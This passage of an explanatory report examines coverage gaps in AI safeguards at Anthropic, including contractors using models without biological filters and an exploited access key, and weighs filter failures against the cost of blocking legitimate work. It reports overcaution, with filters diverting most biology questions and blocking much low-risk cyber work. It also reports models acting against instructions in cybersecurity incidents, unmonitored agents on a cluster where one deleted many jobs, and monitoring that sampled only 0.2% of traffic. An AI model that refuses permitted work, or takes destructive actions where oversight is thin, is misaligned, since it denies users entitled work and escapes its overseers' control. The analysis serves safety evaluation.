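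Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic skills. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

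The lack of misuse is weak evidence about how dangerous the gap was. Righetti's highest estimate of willingness is 0.3 attempts a year per million people with the means. Even if all 50,000 contractors had the means, that rate implies only about a 1.4% chance of an attempt in eleven months. So even if a determined attacker could have exploited the gap, there would probably have been no misuse unless attackers had learned of the gap and sought contract work.

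Such gaps can cancel out years of progress on the filters themselves. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of dangerous attempts where they run, but 1% of attempts come through a channel where they do not. The overall failure rate is then about 2% instead of 1%. Cutting the classifiers' miss rate tenfold would reduce the overall rate only to 1.1%, while closing the gap alone would reduce it to 1%. Anthropic believes the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist, and it retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

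In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Safeguards against misaligned behaviour have gaps in coverage too. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic for signs that a model is acting against its instructions, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the checks cover some categories far more thoroughly than others. The cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating occurred in a category where it sampled 0.2% of the traffic. At that rate, if a model acted harmfully 100 times, there would be an 82% chance that none of those actions was sampled. In another case, Anthropic discovered unmonitored agents on a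 sensitive computing cluster only because one of them had deleted many jobs.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

Developers have to count a filter's false alarms as well as its failures, because a filter that blocked every request would have a failure rate of zero. Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model when it launched Claude Fable 5, because refining the filters first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

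An August 2026 update to the filters reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, test results and coursework now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic verified that the new filters still generally react to harmful and ambiguous requests, but it did not publish failure rates from before and after the change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the filters became better at separating harmless work from dangerous work, or whether the company also accepted more missed attacks. Reducing missed attacks often increases false alarms. In the 2025 retraining experiment, which cut successful attacks 21-fold, the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

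Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of a billion requests are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 of them and refuses 0.05% of the rest will block about 500,000 harmless requests, or roughly 5,000 for each dangerous one it catches. A refusal rate of 0.05% across all users hardly affects most people, but the model may refuse most of a virologist's requests in a day.

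Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than earlier models, so its filters block a large share of low-risk work to catch more of the dangerous requests. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures how much danger a jailbreak adds beyond the tools attackers already have. In 2021, a jailbreak that let a model find a particular serious software flaw would have rated as severe, but today it would rate as adding no danger because every scanner detects the flaw. This gives developers a reason to loosen a filter once open-weight models catch up, since the filter then hinders legitimate users more than it protects anyone. Total risk may still have risen, because attackers can now get the capability elsewhere.

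Developers can reduce false alarms for professionals by exempting those they have vetted. Anthropic, for example, has set up a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive access. But an attacker who gains such access, or steals an approved user's key, faces weaker filters, so each exemption can increase the share of use the filters do not cover.
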